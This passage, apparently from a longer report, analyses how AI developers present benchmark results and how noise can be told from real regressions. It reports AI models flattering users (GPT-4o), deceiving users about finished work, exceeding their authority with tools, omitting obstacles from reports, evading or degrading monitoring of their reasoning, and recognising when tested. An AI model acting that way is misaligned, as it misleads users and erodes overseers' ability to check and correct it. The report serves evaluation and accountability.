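*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined records of 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. It found that some developers could enter several unreleased variants under anonymous names, see how each performed, and have only the released model's score published. In contests the researchers collected between January and March 2025, they identified 27 private variants from Meta, all in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and ten from Google. Meta had another 16 on the site's separate vision leaderboard.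 They found no private variants from academic labs.

They then tried it themselves. They submitted two identical copies of one model without telling the site. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different variants of a larger model, both of which had done well in internal tests. Those scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between.

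The paper also simulates how much a developer gains from private testing, but its figures are inconsistent. The gain is about 100 points for ten variants in a summary box, but about 50 points for 20 variants in the main text. Eight of the 13 authors worked at Cohere, a company whose models compete on the site, and the paper discloses that some authors had submitted models there. *The Leaderboard Illusion* later appeared at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

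The site's operators disputed much of this in LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. They pointed out that the simulated gain depends on how much the scores vary, and that Singh and colleagues chose that amount arbitrarily. They estimated that 50 private tests add about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the excess shrinks towards zero as new votes come in. They also said that any developer could test variants privately, that the policy had been public since March 2024, and that they had evaluated nine unreleased models for Cohere itself.

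LMArena is right about the simulation. The excess is a multiple of the standard error, as in the table above, so the result depends on the standard error chosen. But LMArena's estimate of 11 points from 50 equal variants implies a standard error of about 5 points, while the two identical copies had error margins of roughly 21 points either way. If those are 95% intervals, the standard error was about 11 points, and the best of 27 equal variants would look about 22 points better than it was. That is twice LMArena's estimate but far below 100 points.

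LMArena also objected that the identical copies' scores had overlapping margins of error, so the difference between them was noise. It was noise, since the copies were identical, but a developer that can keep the higher score and discard the lower one still gains 17 points and four places in the ranking without improving its model.

New votes remove the luck from a published score, but not a variant's fit to voters' tastes. Singh and colleagues trained a small model on three mixtures of data, with 0%, 30% and 70% of it from the Arena. As the Arena share rose from 0% to 70%, the model's win rate against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts from the site, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 66.5% to 65.9%. LMArena replied that an AI judge scores ArenaHard, so the gain may not carry over to human votes. That limits what can be concluded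 about the ranking, but the experiment still shows how a model can get much better on one benchmark without improving on another.

Llama 4 came out in April 2025, shortly after Meta's private tests. In its announcement, Meta said that "an experimental chat version" of one model, Llama 4 Maverick, had scored 1,417 on the Arena. The statement was accurate, but few readers would have guessed that the public was getting a different version. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reported that testers noticed the difference, and that Meta had optimised the Arena version for conversation. That version ranked second, but according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*, it dropped to fifth when the Arena adjusted for style, such as length and formatting.

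LMArena released more than 2,000 of the contests for public inspection and added the public version of the model to its site. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters. Meta denied artificially boosting its scores. According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, Meta's departing chief scientist, Yann LeCun, later said that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

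A launch report can contain only true scores and still describe a model that doesn't exist, if it uses different variants for different benchmarks. If one variant scores 80% on coding and 60% on conversation, and another scores 60% on coding and 80% on conversation, a table showing the better score for each benchmark lists 80% for both. Customers get a model that averages 70%, whichever variant the developer releases.

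Singh and colleagues recommended that the site publish every submitted score, with no option to retract, and limit how many private variants each developer can test at once, for example to three. They also asked it to retire open and proprietary models at equal rates, to show models to voters more evenly, and to list every model it removes.

The site has adopted some of this. In its reply, it promised to mark retired models. It also promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would label the score provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. The September 2025 version of LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* (2025) refers to a public log of changes to the site's methods. The April 2026 rules, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), go further. Any model tested anonymously before release now has a preliminary score until enough new votes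 arrive. A developer that offers a model on the Arena before its public release must confirm in writing that the two are identical. The April rules also let a developer choose a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives, for a public test. A later version, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, omits the sentence that allows this.

Those changes deal with luck and swapped models. But developers can still test several variants and receive the results privately, so a reader of the leaderboard can't tell how many variants the winner beat. The operators first defended this in 2025 by saying that they publish a score only for the model a developer releases. Willison was disappointed with that answer, because a developer can submit dozens of variants and use the scores to choose which one to release.

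### Choosing the harness and the effort level

After choosing a variant and a benchmark, a developer still has to choose how to run the test. In an early example from Leech and colleagues, Meta's Llama 65B scored about 30% lower on MMLU in one widely used harness than in two others because of very subtle differences in how they formatted the prompts. The choice of scoring rule also affects results, as the strict and loose scores on IFBench showed.

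About 40% of Astra's reported gain over Sol on ARC-AGI-3 came from a change of harness. OpenAI's table shows Astra at 99.9% and Sol at 7.8%, a gap of 92.1 points, but Astra ran in the Provider Adapter harness and Sol in the Standard harness. With both models in the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and the gap was 54.9 points, which is 37.2 points smaller. Sol would probably have scored higher in the Provider Adapter harness too, as it did on the public games.

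Rivals' scores depend on the harness just as much. OpenAI's table lists Claude Opus 5 at 30.2%, but according to TNW, the same model cleared every level in a harness Nvidia built. So a table of real scores could show Astra far ahead of Opus 5 or level with it.

TNW notes that the Provider Adapter uses documented features that any customer can use, so it would be unfair to call the 99.9% a trick. Running the test with the adapter also cost less, at $18,817 for the best score compared with $26,098 for the 62.7%.

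A less conspicuous example is FrontierCode, a software engineering benchmark. OpenAI says in a footnote that it gave Astra an extra message with instructions, including to avoid unnecessary test files and follow the project's conventions. The message resembles one that Astra receives in Codex, OpenAI's coding product, and OpenAI says it didn't optimise the wording for the benchmark. The footnote is attached only to Astra's scores, which are 3.9 and 5.8 points higher than Sol's on the two versions of the test. A reader can't tell how much of the difference comes from the message, or whether Sol would have done better with a similar one.

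OpenAI's rule of printing the highest score at any effort level inflates scores much as choosing among variants does. If a model does equally well at five effort levels and each score has a standard error of 2 points, the highest of the five will be about 2.3 points too high on average. The inflation cancels out in a comparison of two models if the developer tried the same number of levels for both and the scores are equally noisy. OpenAI doesn't say how many levels it tried for each model in each row.

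### Choosing the comparison, the scale and the chart

A model can look better or worse depending on what it is compared with. Leech and colleagues point out that Anthropic compared Claude 3 with GPT-4 at launch, although a stronger model, GPT-4 Turbo, was already available. When Google launched Gemini, it compared the model's mathematics score from a majority vote over 32 attempts with an OpenAI model's score obtained without a majority vote.

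A launch report should compare an update with the model the customer uses now, because comparing it with an older one can make a loss look like a gain. In Xu and Wu's results for Omni-MATH hard, Sol scored 3.2 points higher than GPT-5.4 but 4.1 points lower than GPT-5.5. A launch table that compared Sol only with GPT-5.4 would have been accurate, but it would have misled customers who had already moved to GPT-5.5.

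Even a column with the right model name can describe a slightly different version from the one a reader uses. OpenAI says in the footnotes that the Sol in its table is the version in its API, Codex and ChatGPT Work, and that the version in ChatGPT Chat is slightly different. It also warns that output from its research environment may differ slightly from ChatGPT's. For someone who uses Sol in ordinary chats, neither column exactly matches the product they have or would get.

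Developers can also choose whether to report a gain in points or as a percentage reduction in errors. Astra scored 1.4 points higher than Sol on both GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and DeepSWE. On GPQA, the score rose from 94.6% to 96.0%, so the share of wrong answers fell by about 26%, from 5.4% to 4.0%. On DeepSWE, the score rose from 72.7% to 74.1%, and errors fell by about 5%. A developer could truthfully describe the GPQA result as "1.4 points better" or "a quarter fewer errors". The second description sounds much more impressive, though it is fair if errors are what cost the customer money.

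When the incumbent's score is low, a difference of a few points can change the ratio a lot. On the recent version of ExploitBench, Astra's 39.0% is seven times Sol's printed score of 5.5%, but only 3.4 times the 11.5% that Sol scored when it hit fewer limits.

Arena scores have the opposite problem, because large numbers can represent slight differences. On the usual Elo scale, a 17-point lead, like the one between the identical copies, means winning about 52.4% of votes, excluding ties.

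The choice of axis in a chart can mislead in much the same way. If the GPQA axis starts at zero, Sol's and Astra's bars are almost the same height. If it starts at 94%, Astra's bar is more than three times as tall, even though the numbers printed on the bars are the same in both charts.

### Changing the scores after publication

Launch scores can also change after people have started reading them. In the *Fortune* article *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post. OpenAI first published the post shortly after 2 p.m. on 3 September, took it down, and put it back up later that afternoon with several scores changed. OpenAI wouldn't disclose why it had taken the post down, but said the reason had nothing to do with the benchmark figures.

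| Score | First copy | Changed to | By the evening of 4 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, hallucination rate (lower is better) | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| Sol, hallucination rate (lower is better) | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| Sol, recent ExploitBench | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5%, under review |
| Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, HealthBench Professional | 56.6% | 58.1% | 58.1% |
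| Claude Opus 5, HealthBench Professional | 54.5% | 56.4% | 56.4% |

The change to Fable 5.1's mathematics score mattered most for the comparison with rivals. Astra's score stayed at 97.6%, but its lead over Fable 5.1 doubled from 9.8 to 19.6 points within hours. Fable 5.1's score in OpenAI's table later went back to 87.8%. Anyone who wrote about the launch that evening could have copied the larger lead in good faith.

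Other changes went against Astra. Both Claude scores rose on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, and Sol's score rose on ExploitBench, which made Astra's gain over Sol look smaller. TNW judges that the changes mostly favoured Astra, which seems fair, but a developer that only wanted to flatter its model would not have raised Claude's HealthBench scores.

The hallucination figures are hard to classify because Astra's improvement over Sol shrank in points but grew as a ratio. Astra's rate was 8.0 points lower than Sol's before the change and 7.4 points lower after it, but Sol's rate was 2.9 times Astra's before and 4.7 times after.

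OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few points depending on the model build, the harness and the run. It said it had made fixes so the numbers were its "best estimate of available model performance". Different research teams at the company calculate different scores and send them to a central team, which makes late corrections plausible. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads evaluation research at Snorkel AI, told Forlini that scores often shift in the last hours before a launch because the settings are still changing.

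One of the changes has a likely innocent explanation. A draft that OpenAI sent to journalists before the launch listed Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score at maximum effort, 98.6%, while the published post lists its score at high effort, 99.9%. OpenAI may have just applied its rule of printing the better score.

By OpenAI's account, neither ExploitBench score for Sol describes what customers get. OpenAI told Forlini that it might go back to 5.5% because the 11.5% came from a reasoning level that customers can't buy, and the table does give 5.5% again. But the 5.5% reflects a limit on turns that customers using maximum effort wouldn't face.

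Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini that "benchmaxxing", or rerunning tests under different conditions to get the highest score, was a possibility. They also complained that the system card, OpenAI's technical document on Astra, doesn't give the number of items in the hallucination benchmark. Without that number, nobody outside OpenAI can judge whether a change from 4.2% to 2% is within the normal variation that OpenAI describes.

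Justified corrections can still make a results table too favourable if the developer checks bad scores more carefully than good ones. People naturally look twice at a result that disappoints them. A developer that reruns a test only when its candidate does badly will catch the errors that hurt the candidate and miss those that help it. Forlini's copies show which numbers changed, but not which ones OpenAI rechecked and left as they were.

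### Are the printed scores accurate?

Even so, the evidence doesn't suggest that launch scores are worthless. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own benchmark tests, compared published GPQA Diamond scores with its own results for eight leading models, each from a different developer. Seven of the published scores came from the developers, and Mistral's came from an outside evaluator whose result the company had endorsed.

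| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Epoch AI's standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | 2.7 |

None of the eight differences is statistically significant, and the largest is 2.8 points. Epoch AI concludes that systematic overestimation is rare. There are older exceptions, however. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues mention that outside researchers measured a Gemini model at 65.22% on MMLU, while Google's own paper had reported 71.8%.

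Epoch AI's test couldn't have caught a small bias. With standard errors of 2 to 3 points, it would flag a published score only if the score was off by about 4 to 6 points, so the 3-point excess from picking the best of ten variants or runs would usually go undetected. Six of the seven developer-reported scores are slightly higher than Epoch AI's, and the average difference across all seven is 1.1 points. That is about the size of the chance error in the average, so it may not reflect a real bias.

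Epoch AI warns that its GPQA result may not apply to other benchmarks. GPQA is one of the few that nearly everyone uses, so a false score on it would be easier to expose than one on a test that only one developer uses.

A check like this tests whether the printed numbers are accurate, but not whether the developer ran other tests and left out the results. In Epoch AI's sample, Llama 4 Maverick's GPQA score held up to within the margin of error. Someone who checked only that score would have found nothing wrong with Meta's reporting, although the model's advertised Arena score came from a version that the public didn't get.

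## What happened when updates were approved on favourable numbers?

A developer sees far more results than it publishes, but it can still approve a bad update because the numbers look good. In the best-documented case, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then one of the models in ChatGPT, in April 2025 and withdrew it within a week. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. Besides flattering them, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

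OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week after the release, gives an unusually full account of the decision. Willison (2025), in a blog post with the same title, compared it to a good postmortem of a service outage.

### How the GPT-4o update got through

OpenAI builds a ChatGPT update from many small changes to training. It tests the changes separately, combines them in one model and then tests the result. The April update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data.

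In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For the feedback change, OpenAI added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This was reasonable to try because a thumbs-down usually means that something has gone wrong, but users sometimes favour answers that agree with them.

Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Testing changes one at a time can easily miss this combined effect. Suppose a model starts to flatter users when that restraint falls below 70% of its original strength, and each of three changes cuts it by 15%. Any one change leaves the restraint at 85%, but all three together leave it at about 61%.

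OpenAI's tests of the combined model before launch included an A/B test, which gives the candidate model to a small share of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's.

| Evidence before launch | Result | Effect on the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests of mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good | In favour |
| A/B test with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model | In favour, and decisive |
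| Hands-on sessions with experienced staff | Some felt the behaviour was slightly off | Against, but outweighed |
| Sycophancy test | None in the release process | None |

OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results because some testers had a bad feeling about it. It released the update and later admitted that this was the wrong decision.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

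### What OpenAI didn't measure and what it overruled

Part of the failure was that OpenAI's release process did not test for sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while and its published rules for model behaviour discourage it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI also had tests for hallucination and deception, but used them more to track progress than to block a release.

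The A/B test couldn't fill the gap. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, preferences between pairs of answers, and how much people used the model. The clicks had just become part of the training, so the test partly measured whether the model had got better at earning them. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

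Even a good feedback measure can hide rare harms in an average. Suppose that after an update, the model's flattery does real harm in one conversation in 1,000, and the user always clicks thumbs-down. If the share of other conversations with a thumbs-up rises from 80% to 82%, the overall share still rises to 81.9%. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so one harmful conversation for every 1,000 users would mean 500,000 a week. In practice, a user whom the model has just flattered into a bad decision probably won't click thumbs-down at all.

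OpenAI did have the testers' doubts as evidence, but gave them too little weight. Willison thinks its biggest mistake was to trust automated tests and A/B results over the people who had talked to the model.

OpenAI had some reason to discount the testers' warning. It was vague, and some of the testers were more worried about tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI doesn't say how often its testers had disliked earlier updates that turned out fine. If they disliked half of those updates, their complaints about this one were weak evidence against it.

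OpenAI could have briefly postponed the launch without scrapping the update. It could have asked the testers what felt off, written a few dozen prompts to provoke that behaviour and run both versions of the model on them. The delay would have caused little disruption, since OpenAI expected the update to be subtle and hadn't announced it.

None of this shows that OpenAI deliberately hid a bad result. It had no sycophancy score to report, and this update had no launch table. OpenAI admits that its release notes included too little about what had changed. Its account of its own mistake may be too favourable in places that outsiders can't check, but the company volunteered the testers' warnings, which make its decision look worse.

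### Has OpenAI kept its promises?

OpenAI's most important promise was to treat problems with a model's hallucination, deception, reliability or personality as possible reasons to block a launch. It committed to blocking launches based on indirect measurements or qualitative evidence, even if A/B tests looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to the release process, give hands-on testing more weight, and explain the known limitations of even small ChatGPT updates. In some cases, it planned to let volunteers try a model before launch.

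OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests of hallucination, deception and emotional reliance, where a user comes to depend on the model. In the reliance test, simulated users hold long conversations and adapt to the model's replies, and OpenAI measures the share of replies that comply with its policies. In 2025, OpenAI's research on emotional reliance was not yet part of its release process. The test covers only part of the GPT-4o problem, because a model can praise a terrible business plan without making anyone dependent on it.

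OpenAI has also documented at least one smaller update. In August 2026, it published a safety document for a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT, with its first dedicated tests for users under 18. It measured safety at the lowest available reasoning settings because those account for the vast majority of use. These results are more informative for an ordinary user than the launch table for Astra, which gives the best score at any effort level.

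Other promises are harder to check. Only people inside OpenAI know how much a tester's unease now counts against a good A/B result. OpenAI could also run very few volunteer trials and still keep its promise to run them "in some cases".

The promise about blocking launches is easier to test, since OpenAI can show it was sincere by stopping a model it wanted to release. It made two relevant decisions in September 2026, with opposite outcomes.

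### GPT-6 Astra: a known loss, released anyway

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra even though it had measured a decline in how easily the model's written reasoning could be monitored, compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists this decline among the most important facts about the launch. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic with a model that sometimes tries* credited OpenAI with disclosing the problem in the launch material, but criticised it for selling a model with a behaviour it hadn't solved.

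In its defence, OpenAI wrote in the system card that the worrying findings came largely from tests where the model was told to evade monitoring, and that Astra was more likely than Sol to respect safety and security restrictions. In realistic workplace tests with the default rules on asking for approval, Astra caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised payment or a leak of private data, 3.0% of the time, compared with 8.0% for Sol. OpenAI also simulated how Astra would behave on its own employees' coding tasks, and found about 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than with Sol.

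The coding result is weaker support than it looks because OpenAI identified misbehaviour in that simulation by judging the model's written reasoning, which had become less informative. Some of the drop in flags could therefore come from missed misbehaviour. The workplace result is less vulnerable to this problem because it comes from counting the model's actions.

OpenAI followed rules set beforehand more closely for some risks than for others. For cyberattacks, its written policy, the Preparedness Framework, set a threshold called Critical. Astra reached that threshold, so the framework required safeguards even for use inside the company. OpenAI paused internal work that didn't comply until it did. Before the launch, OpenAI also said it would initially restrict advanced cybersecurity work to a group of testers.

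The public commitment on monitoring is much looser. In the system card, OpenAI says it will not accept further decline "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that the model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. It gives no figure with that commitment and says it plans to share more in the coming months. The word "further" implies that OpenAI had already accepted the decline from Sol to Astra. An outsider can't tell from this how large a decline would have stopped the release, or whether OpenAI had set any limit before it saw Astra's results.

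### GPT-6.1 Astra: a better model that OpenAI shelved

On 28 September, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported the company's confirmation. The fullest account is a *Wall Street Journal* interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, in Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*.

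GPT-6.1 Astra was better than OpenAI's previous models at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without human help. But Jain said it had regressed from its predecessor in two areas. It was more likely to deceive users about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more likely to exceed its authority, continuing without asking permission and sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

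One of the gains and one of the losses may have had the same cause. The model was less "lazy" than its predecessor, meaning it was less likely to give up when it met an obstacle. A model that persists will finish more tasks, but it will also push past some barriers that are there for a reason. Jain described this as a trade-off. On a benchmark that scores only finished tasks, all of the persistence would count as improvement.

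In 2026, OpenAI stopped the launch of a more capable model because of specific test results against it, whereas in 2025 it had launched the GPT-4o update with good headline results and vague doubts. OpenAI had promised to treat deception as a possible reason to block a launch, so the 2026 decision is the best public evidence that the promise has had some effect.

OpenAI also had less incentive than usual to release the model. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face that summer, and it was investigating other security incidents, so another model that exceeded its authority could have done the company a lot of damage. Shelving the model still had a downside, because OpenAI made the announcement a day before its annual developer conference, where it has often launched products.

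It isn't publicly known whether OpenAI followed a fixed rule when it shelved the release. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Jain as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and on how it reports its work to users. The word "bar" suggests a standard set before the tests, but no press account gives a number, a list of tests or the date OpenAI set it. The bar could be a written threshold or the judgment of a few senior people who had seen the results. Either could lead to a good decision, but only a written threshold would let anyone check that OpenAI applies the same standard to the next model.

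### GPT-6.2 Astra and the limits of user reports

The next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came in November 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents it as better and cheaper than GPT-6 Astra. The new model scored 5.2 points higher on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, at less than a third of the cost. On OpenAI's updated version of GDPval, it scored 6.2 points higher and wrote 22% less text.

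The model's system card reports several regressions. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from the newsletter thezvi, quotes OpenAI as saying that the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. OpenAI also found that they had become easier to trick into giving forbidden help, so it adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse. The newsletter says this only partly fixed the problem.

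The reporting fault resembles one of the reasons for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra two months earlier. In both cases, users could get an overly favourable impression of what the model had done. But leaving out an obstacle may be less serious than misstating an action, and the increase may have been smaller this time. OpenAI may well have been right to stop one model and release the other. Without the scores for GPT-6.1 Astra and a stated limit, however, outsiders can't check that it judged both models by the same standard.

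Monitoring also got worse again in some tests. OpenAI may have judged that the decline was within its limit, or that it had found other evidence of good behaviour. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, which makes alignment scores similar to its predecessor's less reassuring.

In a later collection of reactions, thezvi quotes different complaints from Every, a 30-person company that gets early access to new models. Every called GPT-6.2 Astra "a real step back for writing" and said it stopped too soon on long coding projects. Nobody on the team who tried it switched back to it. OpenAI's launch post, however, describes the model's writing as more direct and specific, with less filler.

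Every's verdict is one team's impression of its own work, not a measurement. Other users in the same collection praised the model's clear writing, and several said it had solved mathematical problems that other models couldn't. Users may disagree about the writing partly because they were writing different things. OpenAI says it trained the model to produce clearer slides, spreadsheets and business documents, and a model could improve at those while getting worse at essays.

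OpenAI acknowledged part of the complaint. When he announced the models, chief executive Sam Altman said the company had more work to do on making them "nice to work with". Personality was on the 2025 list of possible reasons to block a launch. But OpenAI had promised only to consider such problems formally, not to block every model that had one, so the release doesn't show that it broke that promise.

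Artificial Analysis's GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra and Toloka's office workflow result for Sol are much firmer examples of a loss missing from a launch announcement, because each tester ran both the old and the new model. Toloka tested Sol only after its release, so OpenAI couldn't have reported that result at launch. OpenAI probably hadn't detected the loss, just as it hadn't detected sycophancy in the tests of GPT-4o.

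## How can a real regression be told from measurement noise?

Most evaluations vary by a few points, as OpenAI told Forlini, so a developer can attribute a reported 2-point loss to noise. Sometimes that's right, because a new model can score below the current one without being worse. Whether noise is a plausible explanation depends on the size of the chance error, which a tester can calculate or measure.

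### Where the variation comes from

A benchmark's questions are a sample of those it could have included, and the candidate might have scored higher on a different sample. In *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025) tested how often a small part of MMLU-Pro ranks two models in the same order as the full benchmark. For models 2 points apart, no method of choosing ten questions got the order right more than 65% of the time. With 500 randomly chosen questions, the order was right over 90% of the time.

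Related questions provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found that accounting for this tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage.

Language models also choose their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts at the programming tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The score from a single run varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on which run they picked. Some variation remained even at temperature zero, which is supposed to remove the randomness. Computers round numbers as they calculate, and the rounding errors depend on the hardware and on which other requests the server is processing.

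When the grader is another AI model, it adds its own variation. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) reports that one AI grader, run at temperature zero, changed its verdict on 16.2% of repeated items.

Two testers can run the same benchmark with different harnesses. According to The Decoder, Epoch AI compared four popular software libraries for running tests such as GPQA Diamond and found differences in their prompts and temperatures. Testers may also run different sets of problems. OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems, which Epoch AI attributes to infrastructure challenges.

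Finally, the computers that run the model and the test affect the score. Anthropic's *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* reports a 6-point difference on Terminal-Bench 2.0 between the setups with the most and the fewest computing resources. Server faults can also make a model's responses worse for users even when the model hasn't changed. Arnob (2026), in *LLM regression testing*, quotes Anthropic's account of bugs that affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour of August 2025. Anthropic's evaluations didn't detect the problem users were reporting.

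Using more questions and more runs reduces random error, but it doesn't remove the effect of testing the two models with different harnesses or servers. The usual standard error doesn't include that effect either, so the tester has to run both models under the same conditions. Published standard errors also often leave out some of the random variation. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical standard errors are 40% to 60% too small.

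### The standard error of a paired difference

When both models answer the same questions, each question counts as +1 if the candidate gains it, −1 if the candidate loses it and 0 if nothing changes. The change in accuracy is the average of these numbers, and its standard error follows from how much they vary:

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

Here b is the number of items gained, c the number lost and n the total. In the 1,000-item example, the candidate gained 100 items and lost 80:

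√(180 − 20² / 1,000) / 1,000 = √179.6 / 1,000 = 1.34 percentage points

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, so the 2-point gain has an interval from about −0.6 to +4.6. The candidate is probably better, but the test doesn't rule out a small loss.

Someone who had only the two scores, 70% and 72%, would have to treat them as results from unrelated tests, with a standard error of about 2.0 points and an interval from −2.0 to +6.0 for the difference. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, estimate that in typical tests of compressed models, ignoring the pairing makes the error look about 2.2 times too large. The tester may then dismiss a real loss as noise.

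The paired error depends on how many answers changed, so the same 2-point gain can be conclusive or nearly meaningless:

| Items gained | Items lost | Standard error | 95% interval for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0.44 points | +1.1 to +2.9 |
| 100 | 80 | 1.34 points | −0.6 to +4.6 |
| 300 | 280 | 2.41 points | −2.7 to +6.7 |

Miller also gives a formula for the number of questions a test needs. If 18% of answers flip, as in the middle row, a test needs about 3,500 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a real 2-point change. In Miller's own example, detecting a 3-point change takes 969 questions, and Miller suggests that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000.

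### Asking each question many times

A tester who can't get more questions can ask each one several times and average the answers. This reduces the error from randomness in the model's answers but not the error from the choice of questions. In a simple example from Miller, getting two answers per question instead of one cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third. Six answers cut it by five-ninths, and no number of answers could cut it by more than two-thirds.

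*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared the error from random output with the error from the choice of questions across many benchmarks and model pairs. When both models answered the same questions, random output usually contributed more, so averaging repeated answers to each question reduces the noise a lot. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models typically have to differ by 11 points before an unpaired test with one answer per question can tell them apart. Pairing the answers by question reduces this to 8 points, and pairing plus averaging reduces it to between 2 and 4.

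Setting the temperature to zero is a poor way to reduce measurement noise. Miller advises against it because it changes how the model behaves and can increase the error that comes from the choice of questions. The test would also measure different behaviour from what a customer gets at another temperature.

Repeated runs matter even more for finding which answers an update breaks. Suppose both models answer a question correctly 80% of the time. If each answers once, there is a 16% chance (0.8 × 0.2) of a negative flip even though the success rate hasn't changed. If the update instead cuts the success rate from 90% to 50%, a single pair of answers will show a negative flip only 45% of the time (0.9 × 0.5).

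Xu and Wu cite Cacioli's study of small open models for the claim that single answers miss 42% of reliably changed questions and wrongly flag 25% of unchanged ones. The 42% comes from the two Llama models. For those models, 425 questions showed a reliable change when each was answered ten times, but 179 of them showed no change in a single run at temperature zero.

The single run flagged 329 items as changed, and 83 of those (25%) had not reliably changed. Cacioli's abstract also describes the 25% as a share of the unchanged items, but the 83 are only about 5% of the roughly 1,570 unchanged items.

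Even the 42% is uncertain. Under Cacioli's stated rule for the Llama pair, a change of two answers out of ten counts as reliable, but an item that both models get right half the time would change that much by chance about half the time. Cacioli's counts also conflict, with about 426 reliably changed Llama items on the full benchmark but 591 in a subset of it. The single run also used a different temperature from the ten repeated ones, which could account for some of the mismatch.

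Xu and Wu tested how well single answers detect changes by drawing one at random from each model's 50 answers to every question. Of the 457 reliable changes across all their comparisons, the single answers showed no change in 232 (51%) and a change in the wrong direction in 18. Of the 1,868 practically equivalent items, only 51 appeared to change. About half of the apparent negative flips, 87 of 175, were reliable regressions.

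Even with 50 answers, a drop from 35 correct to 25 narrowly fails an ordinary significance test, before any correction for testing hundreds of items. A customer with a limited budget should therefore add questions when it can if it needs only the average, but it has to repeat each task dozens of times if it needs a list of the ones that will break.

### Testing a model against itself

The most direct way to measure noise is to compare a model with itself, since any difference must then come from the test. Kübler and colleagues did this with a small Llama model on 25,282 questions. When they reran the same command at temperature zero, 1.31% of the answers flipped between right and wrong, but accuracy changed by only 0.02 points because the flips nearly cancelled out. Changing the hardware or software used to run the model flipped between 2.4% and 2.8% of answers and moved overall accuracy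 by less than 0.2 points, though the score on one benchmark moved by 0.53 points.

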